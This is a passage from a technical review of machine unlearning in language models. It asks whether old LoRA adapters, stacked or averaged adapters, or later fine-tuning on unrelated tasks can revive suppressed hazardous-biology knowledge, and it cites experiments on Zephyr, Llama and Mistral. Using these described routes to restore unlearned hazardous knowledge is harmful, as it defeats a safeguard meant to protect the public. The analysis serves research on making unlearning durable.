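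They then trained the unlearned models on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 0% to between 14% and 33%, depending on the method. Some of this could be luck, since random guessing would get about a third of such questions right. Their own unlearning method, which penalises growth in the negative scores, still allowed a rise to 13% on Llama, hardly better than RMU's 14%. The difference was clearer on Qwen 2.5 3B, with 13% for their method and 18% to 64% for the others. So opposing neurons probably explain part of the fragility, but not much of it on Llama. This training took place after unlearning, so it could respond to the opposing neurons, whereas an old adapter could only weaken them by coincidence.

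Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for the threshold more directly. They tested models with weights W₀ + tU, moving t from 0 (the original) to 1 (the unlearned model). An adapter that cancelled 20% of U and had no other effect would produce exactly the model at t = 0.8. As t increased, the models often behaved much like the original for a large part of the way and then forgot within a narrow range.

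If that range lies close to t = 1, cancelling a small share of U could restore most of the knowledge. If it lies near t = 0.5, the adapter would have to cancel about half of U. On MUSE, a benchmark built from books and news articles, models lost the ability to reproduce text word for word before they lost the ability to answer questions about it. Moving back from t = 1 reverses this order, so an adapter that cancelled a little of U would probably restore question answering before verbatim recall. A test that only measured verbatim recall could miss this.

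Two changes can also interact when they affect different matrices, in which case the cancelled share is exactly zero. An attention block multiplies its input by a value matrix W_v and later by an output matrix W_o. If unlearning changes the output matrix by U_o and the adapter changes the value matrix by D_v, the product becomes

(W_o + U_o)(W_v + D_v) = W_oW_v + U_oW_v + W_oD_v + U_oD_v

The last term appears only when both changes are present, and it need not favour revival. For example, if each matrix is a single number, with W_o = W_v = 1, U_o = −0.9 and D_v = 0.5, the adapter raises the original model's output from 1 to 1.5 but the unlearned model's only from 0.10 to 0.15. The unlearning has also shrunk the adapter's effect to a tenth.

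### When D is likely to oppose U

The adapter's training ended before U existed, so it did not directly optimize D to oppose U. If D does oppose U, this is a by-product of the two sets of training data.

A rough calculation shows which data would do it. Suppose the developer unlearns with one small step of gradient ascent, and the user trains with one small step of ordinary gradient descent. Let G_f and G_a be the gradients of the original model's error on the forget data and on the adapter's data. Then U = a·G_f and D = −b·G_a, where a and b are the step sizes, and

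c = (b/a) · ⟨G_f, G_a⟩ / ‖G_f‖²

The share is positive when ⟨G_f, G_a⟩ is positive, which is also the condition under which a small step on the adapter's data would lower the error on the forget data. So the adapters most likely to cancel the unlearning are the ones whose training helped with the forgotten material in the first place. (Real training takes many steps, and LoRA restricts the directions that D can take, so this is only a guide.)

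For a single example in a linear layer, the gradient is gxᵀ, the output gradient times the input. The overlap then splits into two factors:

⟨G_f, G_a⟩ = (g_f · g_a)(x_f · x_a)

Both the input factor and the output factor have to be large for an old adapter to cancel the unlearning. Virology papers would produce inputs similar to those from the forgotten biology questions, and an adapter trained on them would often need similar corrections at the output. Customer emails would share fewer features with those questions, at least in layers that represent a text's topic. With RMU, the output factor should be small even for closely related data, because RMU pushes activations towards a random direction and the adapter's training is unlikely to push them the opposite way. If an adapter revived knowledge forgotten through RMU, it would more likely do so by disturbing the block than by cancelling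 RMU's weight changes.

Unrelated data could still overlap if a few directions dominate a layer's inputs. In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) unlearned classes from image classifiers and found that the forget data's activations lay mostly along a handful of directions at every layer. They could measure how far these directions overlapped with those of the retained data. If a language model's activations have a large component that nearly every text shares, x_f · x_a will be large for customer emails as well. Even a low-rank adapter could then overlap with a good part of U. Tang and colleagues also found that a random selection of training examples had no separate directions. An unlearning change for such a selection would have to use directions that ordinary data also use, and many adapters would use those directions too.

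Chen and colleagues make the opposite point about where an unlearning change is safest. The gradient for a weight W_ij contains the factor x_j, the activation of its input channel. If channel j is active only on forgotten content, training on other data cannot change that weight, so any unlearning there survives.

This argument holds for ordinary fine-tuning but not quite for LoRA. Because A starts out random, the product BA has nonzero entries even for a silent channel once training has changed B. These entries have no effect on the adapter's own data, but when a forgotten question activates the channel, they act as a random disturbance to weights that the unlearning changed. On average this cancels none of the unlearning, but even an adapter trained on unrelated data has some effect on such questions.

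### Weight disentanglement

Ideally, the user gets the benefit of the adapter and the model still withholds the forgotten knowledge. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the general property weight disentanglement: each weight change alters the model's behaviour on its own kind of input and nowhere else. For unlearning and an old adapter, this means two things:

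- On the forget data, W₀ + U + D behaves like W₀ + U.
- On the adapter's data, W₀ + U + D behaves like W₀ + D.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this property by counting how often a model with both changes made a different prediction from a model with only the relevant one. They tested CLIP, which matches images with text, on pairs of image classification tasks. The predictions rarely differed when both changes were small, but differed much more often when both were scaled beyond their trained strength. The property was absent from a network with random weights, so it must develop during pre-training.

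The separation was useful but far from complete. In the smallest CLIP model, subtracting a task vector cut average accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%. When the researchers added the vectors of eight tasks, the combined model kept about 76% of the accuracy of separate models on their own tasks. The rest was lost to interference, even though the tasks were different and the researchers had tuned how strongly the sum was applied.

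In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) derived a condition for zero interference by approximating the network as linear in its weights near W₀. Under this approximation, D doesn't change the model's output on the forget data if the inner product of D and the gradient of that output is zero for every forget input. This condition holds if the two tasks use separate internal features, but generally fails if the tasks share features, which the researchers say is common in practice. For instance, customer emails and biology questions both need grammar, so a house-style adapter will almost certainly alter some features that the biology answers use.

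Such a shared feature does not by itself mean revival. In the two-by-two example, D changes the forget output from 0.10 to 0.28, which violates disentanglement, but the adapter adds no more than it adds to the original model. In the suppression example, by contrast, the adapter has no effect on the original model's answer, so a check at W₀ would find no interference. The problem appears only once U has brought the signal close to the threshold. Testing an adapter on the original model therefore cannot establish that it is safe for the unlearned one.

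### Does a larger unlearning change resist better?

In the formula c = cos × ‖D‖/‖U‖, a larger U means that any given adapter cancels a smaller share of the unlearning. Relearning experiments offer some evidence that distance from the original weights protects unlearning, although relearning, unlike adapter transfer, involves further training.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset and then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. For reference, they also retrained the model without those pictures, and it classified about 50% of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reached a similar level. The researchers then trained every model further on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for the weaker unlearning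 methods but stayed at about 50% for the retrained model, so the models from those weaker methods must have kept information about the pictures.

Two properties of the weights predicted which methods would resist. The first was the distance ‖U‖ between the original and unlearned weights. Methods that moved the weights only a little were the most vulnerable. The second was linear mode connectivity, which means that accuracy stays high along the straight line between two models. The vulnerable models were connected to the original, while the more resistant ones and the retrained model were separated from it by a barrier of poor accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues found distance the more reliable predictor. A method designed to create a barrier did so without moving the weights far, and it resisted less well than methods that increased the distance.

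One of the most resistant methods tested is very crude. It adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. After 100 epochs of this, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 46%, and further training on the retain set raised it only to 59%. Like the other resistant methods, it lowered the model's score on ordinary test pictures.

The connectivity result suggests what might happen when an adapter cancels part of U. If every model on the line from W₀ + U back to W₀ works, the adapted model still works and may have recovered some knowledge. If the line crosses a barrier, the adapter might only damage the model.

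Distance turns out to be a poor guide for language models. Chen and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors from two small Llama models and then trained the results on the forget and retain data together. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer as a prompt before it can complete the rest. These are their averages for three methods on the 1B model:

| Method | Distance from original | Extraction strength after unlearning | After relearning |
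|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.126 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.105 | 0.742 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.086 | 0.401 |

NPO and RMU moved the weights by almost the same distance, but RMU's forgotten answers came back far more strongly. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models whose weights moved farther always recovered less. The correlation was only −0.10 without the models made using Chen and colleagues' own unlearning method.

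They propose a different score, which compares U with the weights that matter most for the forget data and subtracts the same comparison for the retain data. Its correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 when models made with their own method are excluded. But the score mainly separates methods that edit selected weights from methods that change all weights slightly. It barely distinguishes the standard methods in the table, which all score close to zero, and it ranks RMU above the other two even though RMU's recovery was much larger. Nobody has tested whether either predictor works for old adapters. The location of U seems the better predictor, since an adapter that never changes the relevant weights cannot cancel U there, however small U is.

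### Several adapters at once

Users often stack adapters, such as one for style and one for a language. The weights become W₀ + U + D₁ + D₂, and the shares of the unlearning that the adapters cancel add up. Two copies of the adapter from the two-by-two example bring the cancelled share to 0.4 and raise the forget output from 0.10 to 0.46.

Adding five copies of the adapter brings the share to 1 and the forget output back to 1.00. But the resulting matrix has 1.0 and 1.2 in its first row and 1.2 and 2.6 in its second, which is far from the identity matrix W₀. A cancelled share of 1 therefore means that the sum has undone U along U's own direction, not that it has restored the original model. In a real network, the changes in other directions might ruin the output.

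Adapters can also offset each other. A second adapter, D₂ = −0.5·uuᵀ with u = (0.6, −0.8), has a top-left entry of −0.18, so adding it to the first adapter returns the forget output to 0.10 and leaves the unlearning intact on this measure. But the off-diagonal entries reinforce each other and reach 0.48, so the pair disturbs the rest of the layer more than either adapter alone.

If the model blocks knowledge only while a suppression signal is above a threshold, adapters that are harmless individually can undo the unlearning when combined. Suppose the threshold is 1, unlearning raises the signal to 1.3, and each adapter lowers it by 0.2. The knowledge stays blocked with one adapter, which leaves the signal at 1.1, but returns with two, which lower it to 0.9. Testing adapters one at a time would not reveal this.

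Researchers have seen forgotten knowledge return when they combined several unlearning changes. In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) made CLIP models unlearn ImageNet classes one after another. Accuracy on a class dropped when the model unlearned it, then partly recovered after the model unlearned other classes. The researchers attribute the recovery to entries with opposite signs in the unlearning changes. To prevent it, they compute every change from the same original model, keep the largest entries, and discard those whose sign disagrees with the majority. Accuracy on forgotten classes then stayed near zero. The method changes several things at once, so its success doesn't prove that opposite signs were the cause. But it fits the algebra, since a later change with a component opposite to an earlier U cancels part of U, whatever the later change was for.

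Anyone with both versions of the model can correct an old adapter in a similar way. They compute U by subtraction and replace D with D + cU, which has a cancelled share of zero. In the two-by-two example, this adds 0.2U and lowers the forget output back to 0.10. The correction does not protect against revival through a threshold, and the corrected change is generally no longer low-rank, so it would not fit in an ordinary adapter file.

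Related adapters interfere more than unrelated ones. *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) trained separate LoRA adapters to erase individual concepts from an image generator and compared how the adapters changed attention outputs. Adapters for similar concepts produced strongly aligned changes, while those for dissimilar concepts produced changes closer to orthogonal. This agrees with the gradient calculation, in which overlap depends on the similarity of the data. Aligned changes interfered with each other even when they had the same purpose, and the researchers had to add a training penalty to reduce the overlap between adapters. An old adapter was trained without a penalty on its overlap with U.

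Adapters can also interfere severely with each other without any unlearning. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) combined four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Simple merging lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 10.5 percentage points and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 18.3 points. At half strength, the combination scored about the same as the model without adapters. A combination that damages general ability this much could hide the revival of unlearned knowledge, because a model that fails at arithmetic may also fail a biology test whose answers it has recovered. Halving the adapters' strength halves the share of the unlearning they cancel, but it also reduces the damage that could hide any revival.

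*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) gives a more favourable theoretical result. It proves that, under suitable conditions in a simplified setting, a weighted average of adapters can still classify each task's data correctly. However, each of those adapters teaches a task, so the result does not directly cover a change meant to stop the model from answering.

Averaging whole models is riskier than stacking, because it weakens the unlearning even if the adapter has no overlap with U. Suppose a user averages an old merged model, W₀ + D, with the unlearned model. The result is W₀ + 0.5U + 0.5D, so half of the unlearning is gone before D has any effect. In the two-by-two example, the forget output is 0.64, compared with 0.28 for adding the adapter at full strength. In the suppression example, the signal falls to 0.6 and the answer returns in full. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model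 merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports a related pattern in image models, where merging preserves shared knowledge and interferes with knowledge that only one model has. Only one of the two models here has the unlearning change, so averaging would tend to dilute it.

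## How well does an adapter work after its base model changes?

Developers also change their models for reasons unrelated to unlearning, and researchers have tested how well old adapters work afterwards. If C is any change to the base model's weights, the changed model with the old adapter has weights W₀ + C + D, and unlearning is the case C = U. An old adapter usually keeps most of its benefit after a modest update but may lose about half after a larger one. Moving weight changes between very different versions of a model can make the receiving model far worse than it was before.

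### Early tests on small models

Sabry and Belz (2024), in *Assessing the Portability of Parameter Matrices Trained by Parameter-Efficient Finetuning Methods*, carried out 1,440 runs on sentiment analysis of reviews. They moved LoRA adapters and three other kinds of add-on module between T5, a small language model, and Flan-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. In most runs, they then trained the module for another 500 to 3,000 steps on its new model. As controls, they started the same training from LoRA's usual starting values and from random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained module. The second control tests whether a moved module helps because of what it learned or only because its values have a suitable mean and variance.

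When the data stayed the same, moved LoRA adapters averaged 60.0% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for adapters that began from the usual starting values and 48.0% for those that began from matched random numbers. All three averages include training after the move, so they are only weak evidence about adapter transfer.

Without that training, the result depended on the direction of the transfer. Modules moved from T5 to Flan-T5 scored up to about 70%. Random modules scored zero, which is possible because the model has to write out the label and may write something else. LoRA adapters moved from Flan-T5 to T5 did not work at all until they were trained further.

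Sabry and Belz suggest that this is because plain T5 has had no training on specific tasks, so its adapter has to learn the whole task. An adapter for Flan-T5 only has to learn what Flan-T5 lacks, and it depends on the model for the rest. The same could happen with unlearning, because the original model has knowledge that the unlearned model no longer shows. For example, an adapter that makes the original Zephyr answer virology questions in a clinic's preferred format may contain only the format and depend on the model for the virology. With that adapter, the unlearned version would give wrong answers in the correct format. The customer-service adapter wouldn't have this problem because it doesn't need virology.

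### Old adapters on updated language models

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PORTLLM*, proposed reusing old adapters unchanged, to save users from retraining them after every update. They trained rank-8 adapters on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, for seven different tests. To imitate a developer's update, they trained Mistral further on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, using a LoRA change of rank 64. They then added the old adapters to the updated model. These are the accuracies on four of the tests:

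| Test | Original model, alone → with adapter | Updated model, alone → with old adapter | Updated model with a newly trained adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.58 → 91.01 | 87.46 → 90.24 | 90.67 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 67.51 → 87.73 | 75.09 → 89.17 | 89.89 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 74.11 → 85.95 | 75.06 → 85.01 | 86.05 |
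| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.37 → 34.04 | 15.16 → 41.32 | 34.95 |

On six of the seven tests, the old adapter came within about a point of a newly trained one. On the seventh, GSM8K, it scored more than six points higher. The old adapter added 28 points to the original model's GSM8K score and 26 to the updated model's, so the gains from the update and the adapter were nearly additive. The new adapter added only 20 points to the updated model's score. But it had just one pass through the training data, with the same learning rate for every test, so weak retraining may explain part of the gap.

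The old adapters also helped after an update to all of Mistral's weights. On the updated model, they raised the BoolQ score from 86.61 to 89.88 and the GSM8K score from 20.55 to 41.24. Khan and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of newly trained adapters.

They also updated Mistral four times in a row and tested the same adapters after each update. BoolQ declined slowly, from 90.24 after the first update to 88.41 after the fourth. GSM8K held up for two updates and then fell to 31.77 by the fourth, slightly below the original model's adapted score. The last update also made the model itself a little worse, but most of the fall came from the adapter, whose contribution on GSM8K shrank from 26 points to 17.

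Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results with Llama 3.1 8B in *ReLoRA*. They trained an adapter on the original model, then trained the model further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order, and tested the adapter with MMLU after each stage. The adapter scored lower on all four updated models than on the original, but still did better than no adapter. This is a weak comparison, because Llama without an adapter scored 26.2% on MMLU in the paper's main experiments, about the same as guessing.

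The paper also reports much worse scores for combining the update (C) and the old adapter (D) at full strength, with 52.4% on MMLU and 35.6% on a test of sorting posts into 20 topics. These may not be results for plain adapter transfer. The method builds a new adapter from a mixture, αC + βD, and adds it to a model that already includes C. The scores are for α = β = 1, which may count the update twice, while plain transfer would be α = 0 and β = 1.

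The most realistic test used a vendor's own update. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters that learn one person's preferences on a phone. Each of 19 users had labelled between 92 and 251 films with one of 15 tags, and the adapter had to predict the user's tag for a new film. The researchers trained the adapters on Qwen3-4B and moved them to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an updated version with the same architecture and vocabulary.

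| Model | Accuracy | Previously correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refresh, with the personal adapter | 58.9% | – |
| After the refresh, old personal adapter copied | 51.6% | 23% |
| After the refresh, personal adapter retrained | 58.3% | 17% |
| After the refresh, general film-tagging adapter only | 44.5% | 37% |

Copied adapters scored 7.2 points lower on average than retrained ones (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 9.5) and did worse for 18 of the 19 users. They still beat a general adapter with no personal data by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for retrained adapters, so copying kept roughly half of the benefit. Retraining also turned 17% of the previously correct answers into wrong ones, so much of the 23% turnover seen with copying would have happened anyway.

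Adapters can transfer better than this from a plain model to its instruction-tuned version. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested such transfers on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, using adapters trained to resist misuse. The transferred adapters showed only marginal and inconsistent differences from adapters trained directly on the instruction-tuned versions. The directly trained ones better resisted attacks spread over several messages, especially on Qwen, where they were also more likely to refuse ordinary programming tasks. Plain to instruction-tuned is also the direction in which moved modules worked immediately in Sabry and Belz's experiments.

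### Moving whole fine-tuning updates

Researchers have also transferred full fine-tuning updates, which are much larger than adapters, between base models. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) computed the change in weights that turned the plain Llama 3.0 8B into its instruction-tuned version and added it to the plain Llama 3.1 8B. They also added the 3.1 update to the plain 3.0 model. The two plain models scored about the same, with 17.3% and 19.3% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and 66.7% and 66.8% on MMLU.

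| Plain model | Instruction-tuning update from | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.0 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.0 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.1 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

The scores depend much more on the update than on the model that received it. Most of the mathematical ability that Llama 3.1 gained from instruction tuning transferred to Llama 3.0 with the weight change. An adapter trained on forgotten material could restore that material to an unlearned model in the same way, though an adapter is a far smaller change than these updates.

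In another experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics data, then added the resulting weight changes to other checkpoints. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. It scored 77.1% with the change from the checkpoint just before it and 70.3% with the change from the end of the previous training stage. Changes from two much earlier checkpoints lowered its score to 17.3% and 19.6%, so transferring old fine-tuning can severely harm performance even when the matrix dimensions match.

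Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close together and joined by a straight line of well-performing models. Siddiqui and colleagues' most resistant image classifiers lacked both properties. If language models behave similarly, old adapters may work worst on the models with the most durable unlearning.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of update. The OpenOrca update improved Mistral's performance on the same abilities as the adapters. The update alone raised accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment test, from 66.86% to 82.91%. By contrast, biomedical papers and Amazon reviews have little to do with most MMLU questions. The Qwen refresh changed both the model's weights and its position encoding, which represents word order. Most unlearning methods don't change the position encoding, so the *Heirloom* result may overstate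 the loss after unlearning.

The amount of training between versions also matters, but it does not alone determine how well an old adapter works. Of the four updated Llama models in *ReLoRA*, the one with the most additional training worked best with the old adapter. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because its last training data, news articles, resembled Llama's original training data.

The tasks also differ in what the adapter must learn. A model that scores at chance on MMLU without an adapter may have learned many of the answers but fail to give them in the required form. An adapter can fix that with a fairly simple change, which might still work after many updates to the base model. Predicting whether a particular person would tag a film "dark comedy" or "violence" requires finer distinctions, learned from at most a couple of hundred examples. None of the studies separated these two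 kinds of benefit, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Learning a house style probably falls between these two cases.

The studies judge success against different baselines. Old adapters compare well with an updated model that has no adapter, but often do worse than the same adapter on its original model. The baseline also affects whether retraining from an old adapter appears to help. Xu and colleagues reached 82.5% on MMLU when they started from the old adapter and 81.4% when they started from scratch. In *Heirloom*, starting from the old personal adapter instead of the vendor's new general one lowered final accuracy by one point.

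Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many individual answers change. In *PORTLLM*, the BoolQ score with the adapter went from 91.01% on the original model to 90.24% on the updated one. Fewer than 1% of the previously correct answers may have become wrong, or as many as 11% if the model also corrected most of its old mistakes. Khan and colleagues did not report the actual figure. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers copied style adapters from the image generator SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from it. The images scored about as well for quality and variety as those from a more careful transfer method, but they reproduced the style less faithfully, which a test of image quality alone would not have shown.

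### Is the mismatch negligible?

Khan and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why old adapters should work. Let D′ be the adapter that the user would have got by training on the updated model. Then

W₀ + C + D′ = (W₀ + C + D) + (D′ − D)

The term in the first brackets is the updated model with the old adapter, and D′ − D is the mismatch. They call the mismatch negligible because its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is small next to that of the bracketed term. For the BoolQ adapter, the norm was 16.80 for the bracketed term and 0.21 for the mismatch, a ratio of about 79. For three other adapters, the ratio was between 127 and 194.

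Comparing the mismatch with the full weights is wrong, because any adapter is small next to them. The paper does not report the adapters' norms, but suppose D and D′ both have norm 0.15. If they have nothing in common (their inner product is zero), their difference has norm √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21, the same as the measured mismatch. The table compares four things a user could add to the updated model.

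| Added to the updated model | Norm of the mismatch with D′ | Share of 16.80 |
|---|---|---|
| D′, the newly trained adapter | 0 | 0% |
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.9% |
| An unrelated adapter of the same size | 0.21 | 1.3% |
| −D′, the exact opposite of the right adapter | 0.30 | 1.8% |

All four mismatches are negligible by the paper's standard. But omitting the adapter makes a clear difference, since the updated Mistral scored 15.16% on GSM8K without one and 34.95% with a newly trained adapter.

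The formal proof has the same flaw. It bounds the mismatch using a case in which D and D′ point in opposite directions, and the mismatch is small even then. By that standard, an adapter that did the reverse of what the user wanted would also work. The same argument would make unlearning negligible, because U is usually small next to W₀. Yet U roughly halved Zephyr's score on hazardous biology.

A more useful number is ‖D′ − D‖/‖D′‖, which divides the size of the mismatch by the size of the adapter. It is 0 for a perfect match, 1 for no adapter and about 1.4 for an unrelated adapter of the same size. The experiments in *PORTLLM* do not depend on the proof, so the old adapters' good scores remain valid but need a different explanation. The reason may be that the updates were modest in size and similar to the tests.

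Even a better measure of the weights may not predict what an adapter does. *DART* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took adapters for a model that turns still images into videos in 40 steps and attached them, unmodified, to a faster version that needs only four. Each adapter's score was its effect on the fast model divided by its effect on the original, so 1 means the effect was fully preserved, 0 means it disappeared and a negative number means it reversed. The scores of six adapters averaged −0.46 and ranged from −1.27 to 0.34. A measure of how well each adapter's weights fitted the new model varied by less than 1% between adapters, so it could not explain the differences in their scores.

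Reducing the number of steps changes the adapter's inputs as well as the weights around it, so it is a harsher test of the adapter than most unlearning. But unlearning can also change a layer's inputs, as RMU does for the layers above the ones it edits.

### Alignment methods and version locks

Several methods adjust an old adapter before adding it to a new model. *LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter that can only strengthen or weaken directions the original weight matrix already uses, then moves it by projecting it onto the new matrix's directions. The tests moved visual-style adapters from an image generator to a smaller version of it. On a measure of image quality and fit to the prompt, the restricted adapter scored 0.3073 after the move and 0.2958 when trained directly on the smaller model. An ordinary rank-32 LoRA adapter scored 0.2466 after the same projection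 and 0.3153 when trained directly.

The projection would do little for an unlearned model. If a square matrix has full rank, its directions span the whole space, so projecting onto all of them changes nothing. The result is then plain adapter transfer, W₀ + U + D. Projecting onto only the strongest directions could remove part of D, but it would not single out the part that opposes U.

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao et al., 2025) moves ordinary adapters between model families, such as Qwen and Llama, by keeping only the strongest directions of both models and computing a mapping between them. The paper reports an average gain of 0.848% over the models without adapters, close to the 0.976% for adapters trained directly on the new model. But the 16 results in its main table average about 0.7% for moved adapters and 1.3% for trained ones. By either average, the trained adapters helped too little for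 the comparison to be very informative. On the test where direct training helped Llama most, it raised accuracy from 56.57% to 60.92%, while the moved adapter reached only 56.67%.

Two separately trained networks can learn similar functions but arrange their internal features differently, so a change to a given weight has a different effect in each. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello et al., 2025) deals with this by using a few labelled examples to compute the gradient of the task's error on the new model. It keeps an entry of the weight change learned on the old model only if its sign is opposite to that of the matching gradient entry, so to a first approximation no remaining entry can increase the task's error. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so most of its features should still be in the same places, and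 an old adapter should need less correction.

*ReLoRA* searches for the best mixture αC + βD as a starting point for further training. In the early tests, the best values of β were 1.8 and 1.9, which means nearly doubling the old adapter's strength, and the best values of α were 0.3 and 0.6. On an unlearned model, if c is the old adapter's cancelled share at normal strength, the mixture's cancelled share would be

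βc − α

assuming that an adapter can represent U accurately. The stronger adapter cancels more of the unlearning, but the added copy of U reinforces it. With β = 1.8 and α = 0.3, the mixture cancels part of the unlearning only if c is above one sixth.

All of these methods are designed to preserve what the adapter does, and none includes a test of whether the new model's own changes survive. If an adapter contains forgotten material, a method that makes the adapter work better on the unlearned model may bring back more of that material.

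Some vendors avoid the problem by tying each adapter to one version of the base model. According to Chen and colleagues, Apple's documentation requires this for its on-device model, which changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. A vendor might want such a rule because, as *Heirloom* shows, an old adapter can load without any error and still give many users worse answers. A company can retrain its own adapters on its servers for each new version, but personal adapters are harder to retrain because the phone may no longer have the user's labels.

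A version lock would also prevent adapters from being applied to an unlearned model, but only if the vendor gives that model a new version number and the software refuses adapters trained on a different version. PEFT does not refuse them, so open models lack this protection.

### What carries over to unlearned models

Unlearning is often a narrow change. RMU barely affected Zephyr's general knowledge, so it is closer to the modest updates in *PORTLLM* than to a move between distant OLMo checkpoints, and the customer-service adapter would probably still work on Zephyr RMU. Adapters are more likely to perform worse if unlearning has badly damaged the model, or if their task is close to the forget set and may depend on knowledge the model no longer shows.

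The closest evidence on whether unlearning survives an old adapter is the GSM8K scores in *PORTLLM*, which show the effect of a base model update with and without the adapter. Training on OpenOrca raised Mistral's score by 8.8 points without the adapter and by 7.3 points with it, so most of the update's effect remained. But that update added an ability, which may be harder to disturb than the suppression of existing knowledge.

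These studies tested whether an adapter still performed the task it was trained for, but none measured knowledge that the base change was meant to remove. An adapter could perform its task perfectly on Zephyr RMU whether the model's biology score stayed at 31% or rose to 60%.

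## What does fine-tuning an unlearned language model tell us about old adapters?

Experiments that fine-tune unlearned models measure whether forgotten knowledge comes back, which the adapter-reuse studies did not. However, the training happens after the unlearning, so these experiments produce W₀ + U + D′ instead of W₀ + U + D. The results suggest that much of the hazardous biology knowledge would return if the company in the Zephyr example replaced its customer-service adapter with a new one trained on Zephyr RMU, but it doesn't follow that the old adapter would also bring it back.

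### Training on unrelated tasks

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to that example. They unlearned hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B-beta with RMU and with NPO, then fine-tuned each result on six tasks unrelated to biology, including school mathematics (GSM8K), sorting news articles and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They tested the model on biology at three points in each run and averaged the scores. The rows marked ILU show results for invariant LLM unlearning, their method for making unlearning more durable.

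| Model | Biology accuracy before fine-tuning | Average during fine-tuning, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 64% | 63% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% |

Fine-tuning restored 26 of the 32 points that RMU had taken off the score. NPO had taken off only 16, and fine-tuning restored 5 of them. The same fine-tuning barely changed the original model's score, so the six tasks do not teach biology, and the rise after RMU comes from revived knowledge.

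The choice of task made almost no difference. RMU's average was 58% or 59% for all six tasks, even those as different as mathematics problems and film reviews. Training a new adapter on customer emails would probably have a similar effect. A short LoRA run might have less effect, though, because these runs continued until accuracy on the task levelled off.

Verbatim text can return in the same way. Wang and colleagues used NPO to unlearn BBC news articles from a Llama 2 model, which cut its score for reproducing them from 58.40 to 2.53. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous references, brought the score back to 57.27.

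ILU works by adding a penalty to the unlearning loss. Let ℓ be the model's error on an ordinary task such as GSM8K, and let w be a number that multiplies the model's outputs and normally equals 1. The penalty is

λ · (dℓ/dw)² at w = 1

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is zero when scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error. Unlearning then tends to end at weights where training on GSM8K has little to correct, at least by this measure. One task was enough to protect against the other five. Using three tasks worked no better, and using the forget set itself worked worse.

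This protection may not carry over to old adapters, because ILU only reduces the pull of further training on the unlearned model.

ILU also looked weaker in a 2026 test of six published unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, five of them released by the group that developed ILU. A researcher fine-tuned each version on GSM8K and measured its knowledge of hazardous biology and its general knowledge (MMLU) before and after. The original Llama scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

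| Unlearning method | Biology, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP (trains the model to say it doesn't know) | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

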